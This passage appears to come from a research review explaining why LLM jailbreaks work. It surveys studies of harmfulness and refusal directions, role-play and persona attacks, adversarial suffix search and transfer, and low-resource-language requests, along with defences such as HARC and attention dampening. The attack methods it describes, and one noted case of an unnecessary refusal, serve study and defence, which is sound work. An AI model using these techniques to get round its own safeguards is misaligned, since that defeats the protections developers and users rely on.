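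This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things in the tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The evidence about jailbreaks is only correlational. Jailbreak prompts generally had low refusal scores at the end of the prompt, but some still had high harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction. This suggests that some attacks reduce refusal directly and leave the model's recognition of harm in place.

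Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by its harmfulness activation and ignores whether the model is about to refuse. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. Latent Guard would still need other safeguards alongside it, because it missed a quarter of the persuasion jailbreaks.

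The two directions can be used to test the explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed. If competing objectives cause a jailbreak, the model should detect the harm but still fail to refuse. If mismatched generalization causes it, the model might not detect the harm, because it never learned to recognise harm in that form.

### Three attacks with three internal signatures

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three attacks: DAN, which gives the model a persona; PAIR, which uses another model to repeatedly reword the request; and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. The researchers derived the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, where one could be strong while the other was weak.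 The researchers also extracted a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. The pattern at layer 27 of Llama was as follows, and Qwen's was similar.

| Prompt | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Persona | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
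| Programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona attack looks like competing objectives, since its harmfulness score was high but its refusal score was low. The programming attack looks like mismatched generalization, because the prompt scored like a harmless one on both measures. The rewording attack is harder to classify. Its harmfulness score was low, which makes sense for a request reworded to sound innocent, but its refusal score was high and the model answered anyway. If the strength of the refusal direction at that point alone determined whether the model refused, it should have refused here.

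Chua and colleagues nonetheless say in summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which doesn't fit the rewording attack. All of these measurements are correlational. They also come only from prompts that worked, so we can't tell from them whether a signature marks a successful jailbreak or just the style of the prompt. Failed persona prompts might have had the same signature.

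In the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were strong once the model had begun to answer. Even in the programming attack, the reply no longer looked like a harmless one. The model therefore internally represented its output as harmful, and why it kept generating it needs a further explanation.

### How far into a reply does safety training reach?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after safety training. They argue that the training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, making the model very likely to open with a refusal. If an attack produces some other opening, safety training has little effect on what follows, and the model continues much as the pretrained model would have.

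This makes Wei and colleagues' account of prefix injection more specific. They held that pretraining makes a model likely to continue after an agreeable opening, and Qi and colleagues add that safety training does little to counter this at that point. To address this, Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the model's probabilities at the early positions, which they argued would make its safety harder to undo. A developer could instead try to extend the effect of safety training further into the reply.

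*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested the second approach on three models, comparing standard preference training with a method that trains in stages. It measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. The staged models also better resisted attacks that write the start of the reply for the model.

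Qi and colleagues' account predicts this result, which comes from a deliberate change to training. But the new method may have changed more than depth, so the link between depth and resistance is still partly a correlation. Standard training also had some effect at those later positions, so shallowness is a matter of degree.

Other measurements support the idea that models register harm partway through a reply without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that normally come before a reply and inserted them in the middle of it. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at these inserted tokens as the reply went on, while the reply's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model may therefore hold the information in a form that it normally uses only at the start of a reply, although this evidence is only correlational.

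### Linking recognition to refusal

If a jailbreak works because the model recognises harm without refusing, training the model to activate the two directions together should make it harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues designed their defence, HARC, to do this. For each harmful prompt, training tries to reduce

loss = max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *f*)

where *h* and *f* measure how closely the model's activations align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is the alignment that the developer wants. Suppose *m* is 0.5. A persona attack with *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1 then gives a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive alignment with either direction. The method applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that recognition can still lead to refusal if it arrives late.

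HARC also trains on written refusals. The researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and on Llama-3.1-8B they found these rates.

| Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of rewording attack | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Success of persuasion attack | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Success of nested-fiction attack | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
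| Success of programming attack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

The average success rate of the four attacks fell from 43.0% to 15.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 9.2% with HARC. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 63.2% to 25.7% and 13.3%, respectively. Training on refusal examples alone therefore achieved more than half of the improvement on each model. HARC's clearer advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless requests. However, its training also includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts, which the ordinary fine-tuning lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from linking the two directions.

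The programming attack is a better test of the theory. HARC strengthens an existing signal, and in the two smaller models this attack left almost no signal before the reply. HARC should therefore help least against this attack, and it did. But on Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the attack's success from 68.8% to 24.2%, a much larger fall than on the 8-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the larger model detects more of the harm in the code. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how the defence works and try to suppress both directions at once.

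### What role play changes

Chowdhury and colleagues compared prompts that worked with prompts that failed. They wrote four role-play templates, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions about the response, and put harmful requests into them. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Role play lowered the four models' refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

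The researchers then asked how much of the usual internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survives the role play. If *r* is the difference without role play and *d* is the difference with it, their score is

score = (*d·r*) / (*r·r*)

The score is one if the difference along the original direction is as strong as before, and zero if it has vanished. With the earlier toy value *r* = (3, 4), a role-play difference of *d* = (1, 0) scores 3/25, or 0.12.

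In the late layers of the three models that had enough examples of both successful and failed attacks, the score for successful attacks was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Harm thus remains detectable in the request but mostly not where the reply begins, as in Chua and colleagues' persona attack. The higher score at the template tokens in failed attacks makes it more likely that this pattern is related to success.

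A short system message confounds the comparison in the Llama and Qwen models, because it came with the plain requests but not with the role-play prompts. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

To test whether the missing difference caused the models to comply, Chowdhury and colleagues added it back at the template tokens. At the best settings, the models again refused every request. This exploratory test used the same requests to find the difference and to measure its effect, so the researchers then intervened on new requests. In one intervention, they moved activations towards the average for requests without the scenario. The rate of harmful answers fell by 54.5 percentage points on Llama, 71.7 on Gemma, 36.5 on Qwen2.5 and 13.2 on Qwen3.

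The activations at the template tokens therefore causally affect refusal under role play. But the same kind of edit also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma, where refusals of harmful requests rose less, by 74.6 points. This kind of edit seems to make the model refuse in general, so it can restore refusal without reversing what the role play did.

The effect of each part of a role-play prompt also depended on the other parts. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the response instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7 points. Adding a persona to both raised them by another 12.4 points. An explanation that adds up a fixed effect for each part would predict these results poorly.

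In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues also traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one layer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points on new requests, and replacing random heads didn't have this effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into a run without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. The heads therefore contribute a good deal to the attack's success but can't produce most of it alone.

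Chowdhury and colleagues had less success determining what the heads respond to. They suspected that the heads respond differently to acting out a scenario and analysing it, but changing the wording of the analysis also changed the results. They also could not trace a route from these heads to later parts of the model. They conclude that the components they found influence refusal together, but do not conclude that these components form a pathway.

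### A pattern across seven attacks

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, looks for what different attacks have in common. They ran seven jailbreak methods on five older models: Llama-2 and Vicuna 1.5 in two sizes each, and Llama-3 8B. They trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, and from about the tenth layer of Llama-2 7B onward, the probes were close to 99% accurate. Using these probes, they then scored how safe each jailbreak prompt appeared. They also found the attention heads that contributed most to words of refusal and words of agreement.

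Prompts that the probe scored as safer also tended to have more output from the agreement heads and less from the refusal heads. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the model, so one measure accounts for roughly 41% to 62% of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation comes from the method itself, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the refusal and agreement words, and then used those words to choose the heads.

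None of this shows causation, as He and colleagues acknowledge for their probes. They calculated how much each head contributed to the output but didn't switch heads off to see whether the jailbreak would fail.

Their data also don't fully support their summary, which says that every method suppresses the refusal heads and strengthens the agreement heads. On Llama-2 7B, two of the seven attacks left the refusal head at 99.97% of its normal output for harmful requests, and on Vicuna 7B, two others left it fully active. One of the two on Llama-2 was a rewording attack, and Chua and colleagues also found an active refusal signal in a successful rewording attack. Suppressing refusal seems to be common in jailbreaks but not necessary.

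He and colleagues also tracked the signals through whole replies. With some jailbreaks, the model began by refusing and then answered the request. In one example on Llama-2 7B, the refusal head was very active for the first few tokens, then faded before the model answered. This suggests that safety training may sometimes be too shallow to maintain a refusal once it has started.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

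If different attacks change different things inside the model, an average over many prompts may not describe any one attack well. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tries to explain individual jailbreaks. For a given prompt, its method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse.

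The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers guess what each direction represents from the texts that activate it most. LOCA pairs the tokens of the jailbreak with those of the plain request, which the model refuses. For every token and direction it then estimates

effect ≈ (slope along the direction) × (distance to the plain request's value)

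The slope measures how quickly a small change would move the first word of the reply towards the one that the plain request produces. LOCA makes the most promising change, recalculates all the estimates because one change can alter the effect of the next, and repeats.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the method restored refusal after about six changes on average, while two earlier methods had usually still not restored it after 20. On Gemma-3-27B, it needed about nine changes and worked only from the middle layers onwards. Kumar and Ahuja also tested a smaller Gemma model and Qwen3-8B. In Llama's early layers, the changes were mostly to the words of the request, but by the middle layers they were more often to template tokens and punctuation. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness appears at the request and refusal at the template.

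One jailbreak prompt told Llama it was in a special developer mode and asked how to buy firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a direction that is usually active on harmful requests, and the other weakened one that is most active on harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt hid the harm partly by making the request resemble ordinary programming.

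LOCA needed five changes at layer 3 for the same prompt, and the last one strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions. The researchers concede that they probably misinterpreted that direction. So LOCA can find a change that works even when no one knows what the change means.

The evidence is causal, since each edit changes the output while the prompt stays the same. But the method mostly counts a reply as a refusal if its first token matches that of the reply to the plain request, and a reply that begins with "I" could be a refusal or an answer. Kumar and Ahuja report cases where this shortcut failed. Also, as in the role-play study, an edit that restores refusal does not necessarily reverse what the jailbreak did. One check would be to make the same edits to harmless prompts of the same form, which the model should still answer.

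### A prediction from inside Claude

Most of this work uses open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, but Anthropic can look inside its own commercial models. In early 2025, its researchers examined a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and the model began to explain how to make one before it refused. The researchers concluded that the model didn't connect the word with the request until it had started to answer, and that it then kept going partly because stopping mid-sentence would have been ungrammatical. Kim and colleagues later found something similar in open models.

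In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a version of the jailbreak that failed, in which the letters of "bomb" were simply separated. They drew an attribution graph, an estimated map of which internal features led the model to produce a particular token. They expected the graph to show that the model refused because it recognised a request to make a bomb, as it did when asked plainly, but it showed almost no influence from the word "make".

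Chen and Lindsey reasoned that, if the graph was right, the model should still refuse when "make" was replaced with "detect", even though this made the question harmless. It did refuse, adding that it didn't give advice about creating explosives. When they asked the same harmless question in the form of the successful jailbreak, the model answered it. Further tests showed that spacing out the letters made the model more likely to refuse than it was with an ordinary question.

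They also tested why the refusal mentioned creating explosives when the user had asked about detecting them. They proposed that the model had already begun a refusal, so it filled in something harmful to refuse. When they suppressed the refusal features, the model completed the sentence with bomb detection instead, which supports this explanation.

This study comes closest in this section to using an internal explanation to make a prediction that was then confirmed. It passes the test of a controlled change on one prompt and one model, and the researchers found behaviour they hadn't expected. However, they predicted an unnecessary refusal, not a new jailbreak. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

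The graph also didn't show why the model refused. When Chen and Lindsey traced the refusal back, they mostly reached error terms, the parts of the model's computation that their tools can't break down into features. They suspect that the spaced-out letters resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence.

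## Why do meaningless suffixes work, and why do they carry over to other models?

Automated search produced adversarial suffixes about a year before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a single string that, when added to almost any harmful request, would stop a model from refusing it. Their method required the model's weights but no theory of how the model refuses.

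### Searching for a suffix

The search relies on the same effect as prefix injection and looks for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening as likely as possible. Starting from an arbitrary string, it uses the model's weights to estimate which token changes would help, tries some of them and keeps the best. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the result usually looks like nonsense, though Zou and colleagues noticed that one suffix contained a phrase that was roughly a request for the agreeable opening.

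They ran the search on 25 harmful requests at once and tested the resulting suffix on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of these with Vicuna 7B and 84% with Llama-2 7B. An earlier search method, with a difference the researchers call seemingly minor, reached 98% with Vicuna and 35% with Llama-2. A month before, Carlini and colleagues had reported that existing methods couldn't reliably attack safety-trained models. They had conjectured that better methods would, and the advance came from improving the search without a better understanding of refusal.

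Nonsense strings could control language models before developers trained the models to refuse. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes strings found by search that worked across many inputs and on more than one model. The strings for GPT-2, which had no safety training, were nonsensical. So gaps in safety training can't be the whole reason that such strings affect a model.

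### How far the suffixes carried

Zou and colleagues then searched for suffixes on two small open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. These were the success rates.

| Model | No attack | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
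| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if it got an answer with any of three short suffixes or with a long one made by joining them. The attacker had a further advantage with PaLM-2, because its replies varied and the researchers checked eight each time. The paper's text gives slightly different figures: 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place, and "up to 84%" for the two models in another.

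Asking only for an agreeable opening succeeded on 5.7% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 13.1% with GPT-4, so the suffixes were much more effective than that instruction. Claude 2's low rate may understate how often the model itself would have complied. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some attempts.

A longer search didn't always produce a suffix that transferred better. In a run on four source models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the suffix kept fitting the source models slightly better. The search seems to have first found weaknesses that the models shared and then ones specific to the source models.

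### What one suffix does to refusal

Arditi and colleagues examined a single adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, a very small chat model. They gave the model 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, each on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the refusal direction was strong for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it was about as weak as for harmless requests.

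They also looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally take most of their information from the request, but with the adversarial suffix present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

The random suffixes show that the harmful words didn't lose influence just because extra text put them further from the reply or made the prompt end strangely. But comparing against random strings doesn't test whether any forceful instruction in the same place would have drawn the heads' attention just as well. The measurements are also correlational, since the researchers didn't restore the direction to see whether the model would refuse again. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that studying one suffix on one model doesn't provide a full account.

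They also note an earlier study's finding that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. The two results may be compatible, because Zhao and colleagues later found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A suffix could leave the harm recognisable in the request but stop that information from reaching the place where the reply begins.

### A thousand suffixes

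In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested this idea on a much larger scale. They ran the search 1,200 times on Gemma-2 2B, using one harmful request each time, and tried the suffixes on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They repeated the main checks on small Qwen and Llama models with 100 suffixes each.

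To find which tokens a suffix acts through, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped chosen tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked the template tokens, while blocking the tokens of the reply only occasionally made one fail. Even when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply, blocking the template tokens defeated most of the attacks. A suffix therefore does more than produce the agreeable opening that the search was designed to elicit.

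They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one successful and one not, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then worked. Together, the two experiments are good causal evidence that these suffixes act mainly through the last few tokens before the reply, where Arditi and colleagues had also taken their measurements.

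Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the information arriving at the last template token came from each part of the prompt. If *y* is the total attention output there and *s* is the suffix's share of it, the suffix's dominance is

dominance = (*s·y*) / (*y·y*)

The scores of all the parts add up to one. For example, suppose *y* = (3, 4), with (3, 3) coming from the suffix and (0, 1) from the request. The suffix then scores 21/25, or 0.84, and the request scores 0.16.

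They compared the adversarial suffixes with random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, forceful demands for a harmless greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak. This is a much harder test than a comparison with random strings alone. The adversarial suffixes still scored about one and a half times as high as the others, and they lowered the request's score much more. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the attention output. But the handwritten jailbreak works without such high dominance, so overwhelming the request is characteristic of these suffixes, not of jailbreaks in general.

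Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 at Gemma's most informative layer, which the researchers had chosen using separate requests. The relationship held among prompts the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of the model complying. Most of the variation between suffixes remains unexplained.

### Using the explanation to weaken and strengthen the attack

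If dominance makes the suffixes work, reducing it should restore refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their strength. This doesn't require identifying the suffix, so it can be done on ordinary prompts too. On test sets where suffixes initially succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores fell by at most one percentage point on a general knowledge test and by about two on a helpfulness test.

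They also changed the search to favour suffixes that the template tokens attended to strongly. This raised the average suffix's success rate across requests from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama. The gain on Qwen, from 35.1% to 38.6%, was small enough to be due to chance.

In both cases, a controlled change had the effect the explanation predicted. But the predictions cover only one family of jailbreaks, and the defence was tested only on suffixes made without it in place. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for suffixes that spread their influence over more links.

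Dominance also measures only how much a suffix contributes, not what it contributes. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that the model processes the suffix as meaningful text. In GPT-2, the internal representations of nonsense triggers were close to those of the search's target text and of other sentences with a similar meaning. This evidence is only correlational, and the model may treat two texts differently even when their representations are close.

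Readable suffixes can also weaken refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes that present a request as fiction or satire. Adding one reduced the activity of refusal features by 72% on average in Gemma-2 2B and 35% in Llama-3.1 8B. In one example on Gemma, a single word about fiction caused most of the drop. A nonsense suffix might work similarly if the model processes it like one of these framings, but nobody has shown this for the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied.

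### Does transfer come from copying another model?

These explanations concern one model at a time. It is not obvious why a suffix that exploits Vicuna's attention heads would also work on GPT-3.5, since the search for the suffix never used GPT-3.5's weights.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the attacks transferred because of how Vicuna was trained. Its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer well between a model and its distilled copy. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable commercial model. Zou and colleagues proposed distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way to see whether attacks on them improved.

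In one reported result, suffixes developed on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from other sources. But the result is an average over several commercial models, so it doesn't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

Two years later, Angell and colleagues tested a more general version of the hypothesis, that attacks transfer because two models represent text similarly. To measure similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activation space. The similarity is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. For example, if the models agree on 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

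Their first test covered 33 types of jailbreak, most of them handwritten. For every pair of very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted fairly well whether it would work on the other. For dissimilar pairs, the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

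The second test was an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours instead of 44. The researchers searched for adversarial suffixes on each student before and after this training. In all three pairs, the suffixes found after training worked better on the teacher.

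This is the best evidence for what Zou and colleagues suspected about Vicuna. The teacher never answered a harmful request, so the student can't have copied its weaknesses directly. The result doesn't prove that similarity itself causes the transfer, because fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once. A student trained in the same way on an unrelated model's answers would be a useful comparison.

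If two models represent text similarly, safety training may well leave gaps in the same places in both, so an attack that exploits a gap in one would also work on the other. Angell and colleagues' results therefore don't require their conclusion that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely a failure of safety training to generalise.

### Transfer between versions of the same model

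Fine-tuned versions of one model should be very similar to each other, so suffixes ought to transfer well between them. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this by fine-tuning each of eight openly released chat models for five tasks, such as mathematics and programming. Suffixes developed on the original model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than suffixes from unrelated models did, but they still worked much less often than suffixes developed directly on each version. For Llama-2 7B, suffixes from the original model worked 24% of the time on average, compared with 47% for those developed directly.

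Tan and colleagues also trained probes to predict which attacks would transfer, using only activations from the original model. They trained each probe on four of the fine-tuned versions and tested it on the fifth. For Llama-2 7B, the probes were about 75% accurate from the middle layers onwards. If only 24% of attacks transfer, always predicting failure would be right 76% of the time, so the probes' accuracy means little unless the test data contained a more even mix of successes and failures.

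A search guided by the probes raised transfer to the Llama-2 7B versions from 24% to 70%, which is a better sign that the probes had found something real. The new search also differed from the old one in other ways, so the probes may not account for the whole increase.

### Failures to transfer

Other researchers have found transfer much less reliable than the 2023 results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. On Gemma 7B, Llama-2 7B and one version of Starling, the average increase in the rate of harmful replies was zero, even though the test used the same requests as the search, which should have made success easier.

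Suffixes also failed to transfer within the Llama-2 family, whether from the 7B model to the 13B model or the reverse. Even suffixes developed on Llama-2 13B raised its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. Zou and colleagues had reported far higher success on Llama-2 7B, but the two teams used different requests and graded the replies differently. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results and don't regard their own as contradicting them. They object to the claim that suffixes transfer universally.

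They found that resistance depended heavily on the type of safety training. The resistant models had learned from comparisons between better and worse replies, while the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate good replies. For example, the researchers trained a Llama-2 model to imitate the safety-trained version's answers. It learned to refuse, giving harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain requests, but the search still found effective suffixes for it within a few steps. Vicuna and Guanaco, the models on which Zou and colleagues developed their suffixes, were also trained by imitation.

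GPT-3.5 is an exception. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences, but Meade and colleagues still reproduced the transfer to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. These results fit the idea that the suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

Lin, He and colleagues (2024) report results that complicate this explanation in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. They developed suffixes on Llama-2 7B, which isn't a copy of ChatGPT, and tried 100 prompts with these suffixes on other models. Thirty worked on GPT-3.5, eight on Vicuna and none on Llama-2 13B. GPT-3.5 may have been easier to attack than the others, whichever model the suffix was developed on.

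They mainly wanted to test whether an attack works better when it targets a model's internal representations. They had found that successful jailbreak prompts were usually closer to harmless prompts in activation space than failed ones were, so they changed the search to push prompts in that direction. The attack's success rate on Llama-2 7B rose from 41% to 69%.

If all models represented harm in the same way, the improved attack should also have transferred better. Lin and colleagues say it didn't, but their results are mixed. Out of 100 requests, successes rose from 8 to 15 on Vicuna and from 2 to 6 on Llama-3 8B, but fell from 30 to 24 on GPT-3.5. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The new attack should also have had more working prompts to transfer, since it succeeded on 75 of these requests on the source model, compared with 40 for the old one. On Vicuna, both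 attacks succeeded exactly one fifth as often as on the source model.

Lin and colleagues conjecture that each model represents harm in its own way. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that this is a matter of degree, since some models are more similar than others and training can bring them closer. But attacks failed to carry over between the two sizes of Llama-2, which doesn't fit easily with an explanation based on similarity. Angell and colleagues didn't study Llama-2, so it isn't known how similar the two sizes are by their measure.

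### Suffix attacks in 2025 and 2026

Yeo and colleagues found the original search method ineffective on both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, so they turned to readable suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues had some success with the original method on the same two models. The difference may be mostly that they ran the search many times to find their strongest suffixes. Their average suffix worked on only 11% of requests with Gemma and 2% with Llama, so someone who tried a few suffixes could reasonably have concluded that the method doesn't work.

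Transfer to unfamiliar models also remains erratic. In Tan and colleagues' tests, suffixes made without access to the original model succeeded on 40% of requests with versions of Llama-2 7B, but on less than 1% with versions of Llama-2 13B and about 1% with versions of Llama-3 8B. The attack can still be strong when the target model's weights are available, as in Ehghaghi and colleagues' 2026 tests on small Qwen2.5 models.

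Nonsense suffixes are also easy to detect. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, and when Lin and colleagues added one to Llama-2 7B, successful suffix attacks fell from 40 to 1 out of 100. Having another model reword the prompt first had the same effect. The filter stopped none of the successful prompts from a different search method that produces fluent text, so it protects against strange-looking input but not against automated search in general.

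All of these success rates come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether a suffix found on such a model would work on a current commercial system.

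## Why does another language, a code or another style get past refusal?

Anyone can translate a request, without the automated search needed to find an adversarial suffix. In October 2023, two teams reported that translation alone could get harmful answers from the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released that June.

### Requests in low-resource languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, four each from high-, mid- and low-resource groups. They added no other disguise, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it engaged with the request on topic. The table below shows some of their results, and its last column, calculated from the others, gives refusals as a share of the clear replies.

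| Language | Success | Refused | Unclear | Refusals among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Hindi (high-resource) | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 93% |
| Bengali (mid-resource) | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic (low-resource) | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 51% |
| Zulu (low-resource) | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 24% |
| Guarani (low-resource) | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 53% |
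| Hmong (low-resource) | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 14% |

Requests in Zulu alone succeeded almost as often as the most popular role-play prompt of the time, which worked on 56% of the same requests. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. If the languages had succeeded independently, that share would have been 84%. Their successes overlapped slightly more than chance would produce, but trying all four still helped the attacker considerably.

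About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 named the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Yong and colleagues noticed that the successful answers were less detailed than those from the role-play prompt, but they didn't score the quality of either.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) began with a pilot of 15 requests in 30 languages. On average, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones. For the main test, native speakers translated 315 requests into nine languages, producing a test set called MultiJail that is still in use. GPT-4 graded the replies after machine translation into English, marking irrelevant or incoherent ones "invalid".

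| Languages | ChatGPT unsafe | ChatGPT invalid | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high) | 4.3% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium) | 11.3% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low) | 14.9% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 6.4% |

These rates are far below those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, apparently because the two papers define "low-resource" differently. Deng and colleagues counted any language that makes up less than 0.1% of a large web crawl. That includes Bengali, which Yong and colleagues put in their middle group. In both studies, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 13% of requests in Bengali.

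The amount of text in a language is also a poor guide to how well refusal works in that particular language. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of requests in both Vietnamese, a high-resource language, and Swahili, a low-resource one. In Thai, a medium-resource language, the figure was 18.1%.

Deng and colleagues then added the popular role-play prompt, in English, to each translated request. ChatGPT's unsafe rate jumped to about 80% in all three language groups, so the choice of language hardly mattered. When they translated the role-play prompt too, the average unsafe rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the instructions meant to mislead it.

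### What the theory predicts, and what would refute it

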